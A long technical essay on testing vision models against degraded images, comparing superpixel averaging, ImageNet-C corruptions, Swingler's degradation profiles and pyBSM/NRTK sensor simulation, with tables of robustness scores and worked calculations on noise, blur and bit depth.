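imgaug's Voronoi transformations could also serve as a control. With a regular grid of 32 by 32 points, no dropped points, full replacement and no maximum size, they average over 1,024 equal cells. Running the same model on this version and on a version with 1,024 superpixels would show how much difference it makes to follow the edges.

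### Superpixels and coarser sensors

A 256 by 256 image cut into 1,024 superpixels has the same number of cells as one divided into a 32 by 32 grid, with an average of 64 pixels per cell in both cases. Averaging the pixels in each cell therefore reduces independent noise about eightfold in either image.

Superpixels and square grid cells differ at the edges of objects. If a square cell lies half on a dark surface with a value of 50 and half on a bright one with a value of 200, its average is 125, a grey that neither surface has. Superpixels split along the edge, so they keep the values 50 and 200. They preserve the outline to within about one original pixel, while the 32 by 32 grid locates it only to within a cell 8 pixels wide, or slightly better if the model can estimate the edge's position from the grey value.

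The superpixel version contains far more information than its 1,024 colours because it also records the shape of every region, which a sensor with 1,024 pixels could not supply. A cell of 64 pixels has a border of about 32 steps, which it shares with its neighbours, so the whole image has around 16,000 border steps. Recording whether each step goes straight, left or right takes about 3 kilobytes, as much as the colours themselves.

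Fine texture with low contrast disappears in both versions. Grass, fabric or brickwork with values between 100 and 130 becomes a flat 115 or so. Superpixels don't cause the aliasing that a coarse grid can, because they average all the pixels in each region and have no fixed grid to interfere with a strong pattern. But strong texture can still make SLIC misplace borders. *Texture-Aware Superpixel Segmentation* (2019) shows that several standard methods badly misplace borders on an artificial image made of textures, because they group pixels by colour and not by pattern. On gravel or foliage, the borders may follow individual stones and leaves and miss the object in front of them.

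The amount of detail lost therefore depends on the scene, which is a problem when simulating a particular camera. Suppose a person seen from a drone covers 8 pixels with a value of 200, on ground with a value of 50. If the person falls inside one square cell of 64 pixels, the cell's value is about 69. If they straddle several cells, the contrast is weaker. With superpixels, the person may get their own region and stay at 200, or SLIC may merge them with the ground into a region with a value of about 69. The outcome depends on the seed positions, the compactness weight and the repair step, none of which corresponds to anything in a camera.

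A superpixel image has no equivalent ground sample distance. If the original covers 1 centimetre per pixel, the version downsampled to 32 by 32 pixels covers 8 centimetres per pixel, which a tester can relate to a camera's altitude or lens. The superpixel version keeps outlines at 1 centimetre but may erase the pattern on a 30-centimetre-wide shirt. Its closest real counterpart is probably the heavy noise reduction in some phone cameras, which also flattens texture and keeps strong edges.

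If testers use superpixels anyway, they should report the loss for each image as well as the number of regions. One measure is explained variation, the share of the image's colour variation that is left after averaging. *Superpixels* (Stutz, Hermans and Leibe, 2016) used it among other scores to compare 28 algorithms. On photographs of 481 by 321 pixels, about 17,000 SLIC regions, each about 3 by 3 pixels, kept 96% of the variation. They also scored almost perfectly for matching hand-drawn outlines, but that means little when regions are so small that nearly every pixel is next to a border.

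### Noise and blur

The noise and blur in real degraded images can both affect where SLIC places superpixel borders. Stutz and colleagues tested this with about 400 superpixels per image. They randomly changed up to 16% of the pixels to black or white, and separately blurred the images by averaging over squares up to 17 pixels wide.

Most algorithms matched the hand-drawn outlines nearly as well with the noise as without it, and Gaussian noise gave similar results. Blur made the match steadily worse, probably because it weakened the edges that the algorithms use. Some algorithms also produced more regions in noisy images and fewer in blurred ones. One of them, Quick Shift, scored better with noise, but only because it produced many more regions and so had more borders that could match the outlines.

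These scores measure whether borders lie near the outlines of objects. They don't measure whether the regions stay the same, and the regions may well change between the outlines. Barcelos, Belém and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation*, point out that methods that follow edges closely can draw irregular contours because they respond to slight variations in colour. Noise creates such variations throughout the image. A higher compactness weight makes the regions steadier, but Stutz and colleagues found that compact regions generally matched fewer of the true outlines.

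The actual noise reduction is slightly less than eightfold, because the calculation assumes that the regions don't depend on the noise, as with a fixed grid. SLIC groups pixels partly by similarity in value, so a pixel with a large positive error is more likely to join a region whose average is already too high. Some of the noise therefore remains as faint blotches, especially when it is strong relative to the compactness weight.

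Even so, averaging over superpixels removes enough noise to help a classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) uses this averaging to improve randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to fool a model. Randomised smoothing adds strong random noise to many copies of the image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the answer is consistent enough, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter it. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also hides more of the image from the classifier.

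Goli and Farnia's remedy is to replace each noisy copy with its superpixel averages before classifying it. With 1,000 regions in an ImageNet photograph, each has about 50 pixels, so the noise would fall about sevenfold if the regions were fixed. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with such a guarantee, rose as follows with SLIC:

| Dataset | Ordinary smoothing | Smoothing with SLIC |
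|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ten classes only) | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 35.1% | 51.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.2% | 80.0% |

Two other superpixel algorithms also beat ordinary smoothing on all four datasets. The ImageNet gain might not be as large on the full thousand classes, where fine texture matters more for telling similar animals apart. Goli and Farnia also give a theorem for regions that depend on the image, but it assumes that the regions change smoothly with the pixel values. SLIC's regions don't, because a tiny change in those values can move a pixel from one region to another. The accuracies don't depend on that theorem, because the original guarantee holds for any classifier, including one that begins by computing superpixels.

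This success calls for caution in sensor tests, because applying superpixels after adding sensor noise denoises the image and may improve accuracy. As with pixelation, the closest way to simulate a coarse sensor is to give all the pixels in a region the same random error.

### Superpixels in robustness tests

There is very little direct evidence that superpixel images predict how a model will perform with a different camera. No published study seems to compare a model's scores on superpixel images with its scores on photographs from a real low-resolution sensor. The transformation comes from libraries used mainly to vary training images, and its small default replacement probability suits that purpose.

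Robustness research has used superpixels to train models and other corruptions to test them. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix* (2021) used a superpixel-based method to train networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It then tested them on Cityscapes-C, which consists of street photographs with 16 of the corruptions from ImageNet-C's code, including pixelation but not superpixels. The method held up well at high severity levels, where most of its competitors struggled. These results are evidence about the value of superpixels in training, but not about whether superpixel images resemble a sensor's output.

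Superpixels are also absent from *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a benchmark for aerial and satellite images, where sensor changes are a common concern. It applies six corruptions (noise, motion blur, downsampling, fog, shadow and stripes) to eight datasets. It lowers resolution by shrinking the image and enlarging it again with bilinear interpolation.

*Bilateral filtering* also smooths texture and keeps strong edges, so results with it give an indirect hint about superpixels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), classifiers kept 62% of their clean accuracy on average after such a filter, but only 24% after a shuffle of image patches that disrupted local shapes. Superpixels might therefore reduce accuracy less than pixelation with the same number of cells, and a test based on them could overestimate how well a model would work with a coarse camera. Nobody appears to have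 checked this directly, although the control with equal cells described above would be almost enough to do so.

### A camera that records superpixels

Superpixel images would be a realistic test for a camera that produced them. In *Computer Vision with a Superpixelation Camera*, Mahalingam, Brown and Ingle (2026) propose such a camera, SuperCam, for devices with little memory. It would divide its sensor into equal rectangles, one for each superpixel, and expose a single randomly chosen pixel in each, so it would never capture the full image. Software outside the sensor would then give every unexposed pixel the value of the nearest exposed one and blur the result. For rectangles 8 pixels wide, the formula in the supplement gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 1.5 pixels.

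This method differs greatly from SLIC despite the shared name. Its cells depend only on where the random points fall. No step in the published algorithm compares colours or detects edges, although Mahalingam and colleagues call the sampling adaptive. Each cell also takes its value from one pixel instead of averaging 64, so the noise is as strong as in a single small pixel. The closest software equivalent is nearest-neighbour downscaling with randomly shifted sampling points, which replaces the regular false stripes of aliasing with irregular errors.

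No prototype exists yet. The simulation assumes an array of single-photon avalanche diodes, detectors that each register at most one photon in a short frame. It starts from an ordinary photograph. In each frame, a pixel of brightness I registers a photon with probability 1 − e^(−cI), where the constant c sets the exposure. The simulation then adds up many frames and applies a logarithm to correct for photons that arrived while a detector was already occupied.

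Mahalingam and colleagues then ran three existing models on the simulated images: SAM 2, which outlines objects, YOLOv12, which detects them, and Depth Anything V2, which estimates distance. They compared SuperCam mainly with SNIC, a faster relative of SLIC, at equal memory. SuperCam's regions leaked across the true outlines at most half as much as SNIC's, and the models generally did better with its images. With more memory, the scores approached those for the full photographs. YOLOv12 mostly missed small objects, which the team regards as a fundamental limit of the approach.

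The comparison with SNIC favours SuperCam, because SNIC has to store a whole image before it can divide it. The team had to shrink SNIC's images first to fit the memory limit, much as the maximum-size setting does in Albumentations. Plain downscaling is a fairer comparison. The team reports that SuperCam's object detection results were comparable to those for downsampled images of matching resolution. SuperCam also needs about 10 units of memory per superpixel, presumably bytes, while an ordinary colour pixel needs 3. A plain low-resolution image could therefore have about three times as many pixels as SuperCam has superpixels in the same memory.

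Blurring the superpixels improved the results of all three models with both SNIC and SuperCam. The blur adds no detail, so some of the earlier drop in performance probably came from the hard borders between flat patches, which would have been rare in the models' training data. An unblurred SLIC image has such borders throughout, so they could partly account for a low score.

The team also applied the method to recordings from a real single-photon sensor. The models gave results similar to those for the full recordings, apart from some small objects, but the only evidence is example pictures from a few scenes, without scores. A tester preparing a model for this camera should copy its random sampling, filling and blurring rather than use SLIC, which would give the model cleaner outlines and less noise than the camera could deliver.

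## The case for simple image operations as stress tests

Superpixels imitate a camera badly, but a stress test does not have to imitate one. Its aim is to expose a model's weaknesses.

Such tests are easy to run and repeat. A few lines of code can degrade a labelled photograph without changing its label, since a blurred picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Every model gets the same pictures, so differences in score come from the models. Each operation also changes only one property of the image, so if accuracy falls under blur but not under noise, the developer knows which problem to work on. The Croatian field trial could not separate causes in this way.

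Hendrycks and Dietterich define the quantity that such a test estimates as an average:

corruption robustness = average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here x is a clean image with the correct label y, c is a corruption, and f(c(x)) is the model's answer for the corrupted image. In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs, but ImageNet-C weights its corruption types equally, so frosted glass counts as much as defocus. Research on adversarial attacks looks for the worst small change to each image instead of averaging over corruptions.

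### ImageNet-C

The benchmark has 15 corruption types: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 test sets from the same ImageNet validation images.

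Researchers should not train models on the 15 corruption types used to test them. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, and expect researchers to declare any use of the 15 types. They supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers can tune a model without using the test corruptions. Because the list of test corruptions is fixed, researchers cannot pick only those on which their method performs best.

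Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted images as files and prefer these to newly computed ones, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent". The fog patterns are random, for example, but every model is tested on the same ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, generated the corruptions in memory instead and warn that this can change results, especially for corruptions with fine detail.

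### How the noise differs from a sensor's

YAMLE's adapted copy of the code gives the strength of each noise corruption for images of the standard size:

| Severity level | Gaussian: standard deviation, on the 0–255 scale | Shot: photons at white | Impulse: share of colour values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 3% |
| 2 | 31 | 25 | 6% |
| 3 | 46 | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 66 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 97 | 3 | 27% |

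The Gaussian corruption adds a random number from a bell curve to every colour value, then clips the result to between 0 and 255. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light, but unlike real shot noise, it is equally strong in dark and bright areas. Clipping removes the negative errors from black areas, so at level 5 they brighten to an average of about 39.

The shot-noise corruption treats the file value as an amount of light, which is the error described in the section on downscaling. At level 5, white equals three photons, so every colour value becomes 0, 85, 170 or 255. Black stays completely black because the function includes no read noise or dark current. Even level 1 is strong, with noise in a white area equal to 13% of the signal. With the tone curve used earlier (light to the power 1/2.2), a camera limited by shot noise would match that only if white corresponded to about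 12 electrons, whereas NRTK's default sensor holds up to 100,000.

Impulse noise replaces colour values with 0 or 255. The code selects red, green and blue values independently, so at level 5 about 61% of pixels have at least one replaced value. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest bit errors as a cause. Defective sensor pixels look different because they stay in the same place from picture to picture and demosaicing spreads their errors to neighbouring pixels.

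All three corruptions also apply noise to each pixel independently, after the camera has processed the image. These simplifications matter little for a stress test, because a low score still shows that the noise disturbs something the model relies on. It doesn't show how dark a scene must be before the model fails with a real camera.

### Scores since 2019

The main score, mean corruption error, divides each model's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an early network, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. In the original results, the newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Most of that improvement came from better accuracy in general. Measured from its own clean accuracy, ResNet-50 lost about 5% more than AlexNet. Clean accuracy did not fully determine the score, though. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but scored better on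 corrupted ones, at 73.4.

Researchers then found training methods that lowered ResNet-50's score on the benchmark to 53.6 while its clean error stayed at about 24%, so clean error alone would not have shown the improvement.

Recent models score far lower. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's image model of that name, compares several large models by training a simple linear classifier on the fixed features of each:

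| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

The comparison with 2019 is rough, because these models received images 448 to 512 pixels wide instead of 224, but the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that errors fell. Even if 19.6 is a plain error rate and not a mean corruption error, it is far below the plain error rate of about 58% that Mintun and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table also supports the case for stress tests, because the five models are within two points of each other on clean images, while the worst corruption score is 1.7 times the best.

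Researchers have also applied the method to other tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the same kind of score for vision-language models, and *uTHCD-C* (2026) corrupts handwritten Tamil characters. In the handwriting test, MnasNet and ShuffleNet both exceeded 97% accuracy on clean characters, but their corruption errors were more than twice ConvNeXt's.

Corruption tests sometimes rank models in the same order as clean accuracy does. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested five video models with six corruptions. The best model, V-JEPA 2.1, kept 87% of its clean accuracy on average, and 97% when elastic stretching, which sharply reduced every model's accuracy, was excluded. Without that corruption, the models ranked in the same order by share of accuracy kept as by clean accuracy.

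In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine kinds of common edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, shift a model's internal features. They found six large models from OpenAI and Meta generally not robust, a more pessimistic conclusion than the DINOv3 scores suggest. Both results can hold, because features can shift without changing the model's answer. Accuracy can also fall when features hardly move. In the video study, VideoPrism kept only 66% of its accuracy even though its features had a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means no change in direction. Liu and colleagues found that their measures could predict losses in accuracy, but a tester who has labels should measure accuracy directly.

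### Swingler's degradation profiles

Five severity levels give only a coarse curve. *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (Swingler, 2022) used 30 levels for each of 14 operators, on 590 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Swingler calls the curve of accuracy against level a *degradation profile*. He also tracked the probability that the network gave the correct label and that label's rank among all 1,000. These measures can reveal a decline before the top answer changes.

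The table gives the point at which each network's accuracy fell to 50%:

| Operator | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of blur (5 by 5 average) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Pixels swapped at random across the image | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| Pixels given a random colour | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Pixels swapped with a neighbour | 56% | 56% | 78% |
| Area covered by small black boxes | 3% | 8% | 7% |
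| Colours left in the image | 151 | 8 | 85 |

Blur was among the most damaging operators. Two rounds of it are roughly equivalent to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and five rounds to one with a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels. ImageNet-C's extra Gaussian blur corruption uses standard deviations of 2 and 3 pixels at severity levels 2 and 3, so these networks would probably lose about half their accuracy in the middle of its severity range.

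Swapping distant pixels did about as much harm as inserting random colours, presumably because a pixel from elsewhere is the wrong colour for its new place. Swapping neighbouring pixels did much less harm. No camera swaps pixels, but the result suggests that these networks are vulnerable to isolated wrong values, and a sensor with many defective pixels might expose this weakness.

Swingler concludes that the networks tolerate reduced palettes well. All three kept about 80% accuracy in greyscale, and EfficientNetB0 reached 55% with eight colours (one bit each for red, green and blue). ResNet50 was much less tolerant. The eight-colour result is compatible with NRTK's bit-depth example, because that example simulated the sensor's conversion step rather than the rounding of a finished photograph. Swingler's operator rounds upwards, so with two levels per colour, black becomes mid-grey. Some of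 the lost accuracy may therefore come from the change in brightness.

The profiles are better for comparing networks than for comparing operators. Swingler chose each operator's step size so that accuracy would approach zero by level 30, so level 10 of blur and level 10 of fog are not comparable. The photographs also came from the networks' training data, and he selected those that ResNet50 classified correctly. These include images that ResNet50 barely got right, which may make it look more fragile than the other networks.

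Swingler argues that people could still recognise the degraded objects, and shows examples, but he did not test this with people. The assumption that an image keeps its label fails once the degradation is strong enough. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. A wrong answer about an object that nobody could see does not show a weakness in the model. Such errors distort absolute scores more than rankings, since every model is tested on the same images.

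### Training images that resemble the test

A stress test becomes less informative once developers train for it, even by accident. Mintun and colleagues showed that keeping the exact test corruptions out of training does not prevent this. They trained small classifiers with different augmentations (random changes to the training images), none of which included motion blur. Compared with training on clean images, colour changes did not improve performance on motion blur, but geometric changes improved it a lot, because overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like blur.

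To measure this resemblance, they ran images through a classifier before and after a transformation and averaged the change in the classifier's internal features. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average change and that of the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest sample because networks learn well from rare examples. Errors on impulse noise, for instance, stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, shorter distances generally went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

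They then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, with strengths at which an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as before:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

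Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set of corruptions. The new corruptions were not simply harder, because errors did not consistently rise for models that did not depend mainly on augmentation.

This is a serious objection to reading an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped researchers would. The scores still have some value, since DeepAugment with AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, and Mintun and colleagues think that broad mixtures of augmentations help with unfamiliar corruptions. They propose holding out whole types of corruption for the final test, just as researchers hold out images. The four extra types in ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve as that test.

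When Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested models on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, training on all the corruptions but one barely improved accuracy on the one left out. Results still depend heavily on which corruptions are held out. If Mintun and colleagues had omitted two of the ten new corruptions from their test set, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored within 0.2 points of ordinary training.

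### Blur and fog under the name of sensor noise

The names of corruptions can also mislead. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Their "sensor noise" consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog, none of which simulates shot noise or read noise. One model, π0.5, succeeded in 93.5% of these trials without adaptation, and a reader could easily take this as evidence that it works with a noisy camera.

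The label and the five effects come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for robot models, and researchers still use them. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports gains under "sensor-noise" perturbations. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) breaks the category down by effect. It reports 74.2% overall, with 87.8% for motion blur and 85.7% for glass blur. The losses come mainly from zoom blur, fog and strong Gaussian blur.

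Testing a model with blur cannot replace testing it with noise. *StableVLA* (2026) reports the two separately. On a set of tasks with varied objects, the success rate was 96.0% with clean images. At corruption level 5, it was 83.0% with Gaussian noise, 20.2% with Gaussian blur and 98.6% with fog. On longer tasks, noise and blur each reduced the success rate to below 4%.

Even ImageNet-C's own categories are not entirely reliable. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaved more like noise than blur in their experiments, probably because it shuffles pixels. Bad labels are a reporting problem that doesn't count against the operations themselves, and reporting each operation separately, with its settings, fixes it.

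### Combined effects

A photo taken with a phone at dusk may have noise, motion blur from a long exposure and compression artifacts all at once. ImageNet-C applies only one corruption to each image, although its files are also stored with light JPEG compression. Testing corruptions separately can underestimate their combined effect, as the ship-detection study found with severe blur and severe noise.

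Testing every combination is impractical. ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types form 105 pairs, and testing each type in a pair at five severity levels would take 2,625 test sets instead of 75, before counting different orders. The order matters because blurring an image after adding noise removes most of the noise. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel reduces independent noise to about 28% of its strength, so ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise would fall from 20 brightness levels to about 6. If the blur comes first, as it does in a camera, the noise stays at 20.

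Testers can keep the single corruptions for diagnosis and add a few combinations they expect in use, applied in the order a camera would produce them. To choose realistic strengths for the combinations, they need to know something about the lens, exposure and sensor.

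## The case for simulating the sensor

Supporters of sensor simulation choose an aperture, pixel pitch, exposure and distance, then calculate the resulting blur and noise. Camera datasheets list pixel pitch but not a rating such as "blur severity 3", so a result in physical units can guide a purchase or a flight plan. For example, if a simulated test found that a detector tolerates pixels 3 centimetres wide on the ground, the camera from the Croatian trial could fly at up to about 125 metres.

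pyBSM, short for Python Based Sensor Model, is an open-source package for such tests. According to pyBSM's *Introduction*, it differs from generic augmentation libraries because it changes known camera parameters. Ideally, the result would match a new photograph from the altered camera.

Changing one part of a real camera changes several properties of the image at once. The table shows this for a small satellite camera with a 5-centimetre aperture, 500 kilometres above the ground. The pixel pitch (6 micrometres), the read noise (12.5 electrons) and the formula for the electron count come from *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*. The electron counts are for green light from a surface that reflects 30% of overhead sunlight.

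| Focal length | Ground sample distance | Electrons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 30 m | 17,000 | 130 |
| 0.2 m | 15 m | 4,500 | 66 |
| 0.5 m | 6 m | 720 | 24 |
| 1.0 m | 3 m | 180 | 10 |

A longer lens magnifies the ground but spreads the same light over more pixels. Increasing the focal length from 0.1 to 1 metre makes the pixels ten times finer on the ground and the signal-to-noise ratio 13 times lower. Whatever the focal length, the aperture blurs out green stripes that repeat more often than every 5.5 metres. Shrinking an image without adjusting its noise therefore doesn't simulate any camera in the table.

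### How pyBSM builds an image

*pyBSM* (LeMaster and Eismann, 2017) gave researchers open access to functions common to all models of optical and infrared cameras. Much of the package came from an older sensor model, and one of the paper's two examples tested an object-detection algorithm.

The simulation starts from a sharp source image and can only make it worse:

1. Describe the camera that took the source image. If its settings are unknown, a function in pyBSM's *RefImage* estimates values "consistent with this image".
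2. Convert the pixel values to electrons, using the exposure time, the light-sensitive area of each pixel and the share of photons that free an electron.
3. Blur the image with the combined effect of the atmosphere, camera movement, lens and pixels.
4. Resample it to the new ground sample distance.
5. Add shot noise and the random errors of the electronics.
6. Account for rounding to the chosen bit depth.

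pyBSM returns three versions of the image: the electron counts before any blur, the blurred and resampled image, and the noisy one. Testing a model on all three would show whether lost detail or noise does more harm. The 2019 satellite study blurs first and converts to electrons afterwards, which gives the same result, because both steps are linear. The noise has to come after both.

pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* describes blur with transfer functions. A transfer function gives the share of contrast that survives for stripes of each width, and multiplying the functions for the separate causes of blur gives the total. The telescope in NRTK's introductory example has a 4-metre focal length, a 27.5-centimetre aperture and 8-micrometre pixels, and points straight down from 9,000 metres. For stripes that repeat every 5.6 centimetres on the ground, diffraction leaves 58% of the contrast, averaging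 over each pixel keeps 84% of that, and a vibration of a quarter of a pixel keeps 88% of what remains. Together they leave 43% of the contrast, and turbulent air would lower it further.

For this telescope looking straight down, the standard formula in pyBSM's *Useful Calculations* gives a ground sample distance of 1.8 centimetres. The example's source photograph is slightly less detailed, at 1.9 centimetres per pixel, since a tank 3.19 metres wide spans about 165 pixels. The example instead places the tank 10,000 metres to the side, which increases the distance to about 13,450 metres and the width each pixel covers to 2.7 centimetres. The photograph has enough detail for that view.

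### NRTK's drone demonstration

NRTK uses pyBSM to make a series of images in which one or more camera settings change step by step. Its demonstration tests the small detector YOLO11 on images made this way from one drone photograph in VisDrone, a collection of labelled aerial images. Nobody recorded the camera's settings, so the demonstration uses a guessed altitude of 75 metres and estimates the image scale from the people in the photograph. If they are 1.7 metres tall on average, their span of about 58 pixels gives 2.9 centimetres per pixel.

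The demonstration shows pictures for pixel pitches from 1 to 100 micrometres, but scores 30 pitches from 20 to 200 micrometres and every bit depth from 1 to 16. The software warned that one picture, almost certainly the one for 1 micrometre, "should not be trusted" because it needed finer detail than the source contains.

The overall score, average precision measured against the detector's own detections in the clean image, generally fell as the pitch grew. The score for people stayed near 0.5 across almost the whole range. The detector still found the only motorcycle after small changes but missed it after larger ones, and at large pitches it reported buses and traffic lights that it had not found in the clean image. In the bit-depth test, cars needed the most bits to reach a perfect score, and at about 3 bits the detector labelled one object a boat.

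These scores are coarse because there are so few objects. The clean detections were 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and 1 motorcycle. The overall score weights these four classes equally, so losing the motorcycle lowers it by 0.25, as much as losing all 15 cars. A score of 0.5 for people roughly corresponds to finding two of the five.

The scores measure consistency with the detections on the clean images, not accuracy, so a degraded image could lose points even when the detector corrects a mistake it made on the clean one. Comparing the detections with VisDrone's human labels would test accuracy on the same series of images.

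The pitch test has a more serious flaw. Its code increases the distance between pixel centres but not the light-sensitive width of each pixel. At ten times the original pitch, only 1% of the sensor's area would record light. The pixels would collect no extra light and would average over very little of the scene, so the result resembles nearest-neighbour downscaling, with its aliasing, more than a sensor with large pixels. To simulate larger pixels, a tester has to increase both the pitch and the light-sensitive width.

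Simulation is also slow. Detection on the clean version of the single photograph took 34 milliseconds, while each evaluation with simulation took about 17 seconds. At that speed, running 30 pitches on the 5,000 COCO validation images would take about a month on the same computer. A tester could shorten this by shrinking the images or using several machines.

### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

NRTK suggests testing bit depth when a model trained on 16-bit images has to work with a low-power 4-bit sensor. The sensor in the 2019 satellite study holds up to 40,300 electrons per pixel and normally uses 13 bits. Dividing its capacity by the number of levels gives the size of each step, and dividing the step by √12 gives the typical rounding error:

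| Bit depth | Levels | Electrons per step | Typical error in electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 157 | 45 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,519 | 727 |

At 8 bits, rounding error matters only in the shadows. A pixel with 20,000 electrons has shot noise of 141 electrons, three times the rounding error. For a pixel with 1,000 electrons, rounding raises the total noise from 34 electrons to 57 and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 29 to 18. Rounding error exceeds all other noise combined below about 1,900 electrons, or 5% of the sensor's capacity.

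At 4 bits, rounding error no longer behaves like noise. Any pixel with fewer than about 1,260 electrons becomes zero, so the darkest 3% of the range turns black. Two neighbouring surfaces with 16,500 and 18,500 electrons, which would be 13 levels apart at 8 bits, both round to level 7, so the edge between them disappears.

Representing rounding as random noise is a fair approximation at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it would produce grain where a real converter produces flat bands. The documentation for pyBSM's main simulation function describes the final image as electron counts with Poisson and Gaussian noise, with no rounded version, so bit depth may enter the calculation only as extra noise. Counting the distinct values in the electron image, before any conversion to a picture file, would show whether the function rounds them.

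Rounding a finished photograph to 4 bits is much milder, because the tone curve has already brightened the shadows. With the approximate curve used earlier (light to the power 1/2.2), only pixels below 0.05% of the maximum light, or about 20 electrons on this sensor, would become black. Swingler, who rounded finished photographs, also used a looser standard than NRTK. He counted correct labels, while a perfect score in NRTK's test requires the detections to fully match the earlier ones.

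### Choosing a lens for a neural network

A designer can use the same kind of simulation to decide how much light to give up for finer pixels. For the 2019 satellite study, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used 35,000 satellite images in 35 classes, such as swimming pools and solar farms. They degraded the whole collection to simulate each camera design and retrained their networks on the result. They mainly scored each network by how well they could use its features to find other images of the same class.

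Each design has an optical Q, which is the wavelength times the F-number, divided by the pixel pitch. At a Q of 2 or more, the lens blurs the image enough to prevent aliasing. The networks did best at a Q of about 0.48, while a standard equation that predicts how well human analysts can interpret an image peaked at 0.84.

With the same aperture and pitch, the best focal length for the networks was therefore 57% of the equation's optimum, which gave each pixel about three times as much light. The networks apparently gained more from low noise than they lost to aliasing and coarse pixels. But the equation is intended for a Q between 1 and 2, as the study acknowledges, and its peak at 0.84 is outside that range.

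The best focal length also depended on the object. It was 0.3 metres for swimming pools and 0.8 metres for solar farms, perhaps because coarse sampling preserves a pool's colour but not a solar farm's grid pattern.

These results apply to a network that trains on images from its future camera, but a tester usually has a finished model. The study also included a network trained only on ordinary photographs, whose score peaked at a Q of 0.83, close to the human equation. That peak score was about 0.045, compared with about 0.03 for a random ordering of the images and 0.21 to 0.26 for the networks trained on satellite images, so the position of the peak means little. Testers therefore cannot assume that a Q of 0.48 would suit an existing model.

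### Lens blur and camera noise in street scenes

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother found ImageNet-C's corruptions rather unrealistic and added their own versions of lens blur and camera noise. They generated the blur with Zemax, a program for designing lenses. The blur gets stronger towards the edges of the image, as with a real lens, whereas ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur is the same everywhere. For the noise, they added brightness and colour errors to linear light values. Dark areas come out noisier than bright ones, which matches the earlier calculation for files with a tone curve.

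The tested networks label every pixel of a street photograph. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. For both kinds of noise, each score is an average over the three mildest severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Lens blur | Gaussian blur | Camera noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 60.1 | 29.7 | 5.5 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 14.9 |
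| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 57.7 | 30.9 | 6.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 49.1 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 61.1 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 15.6 |

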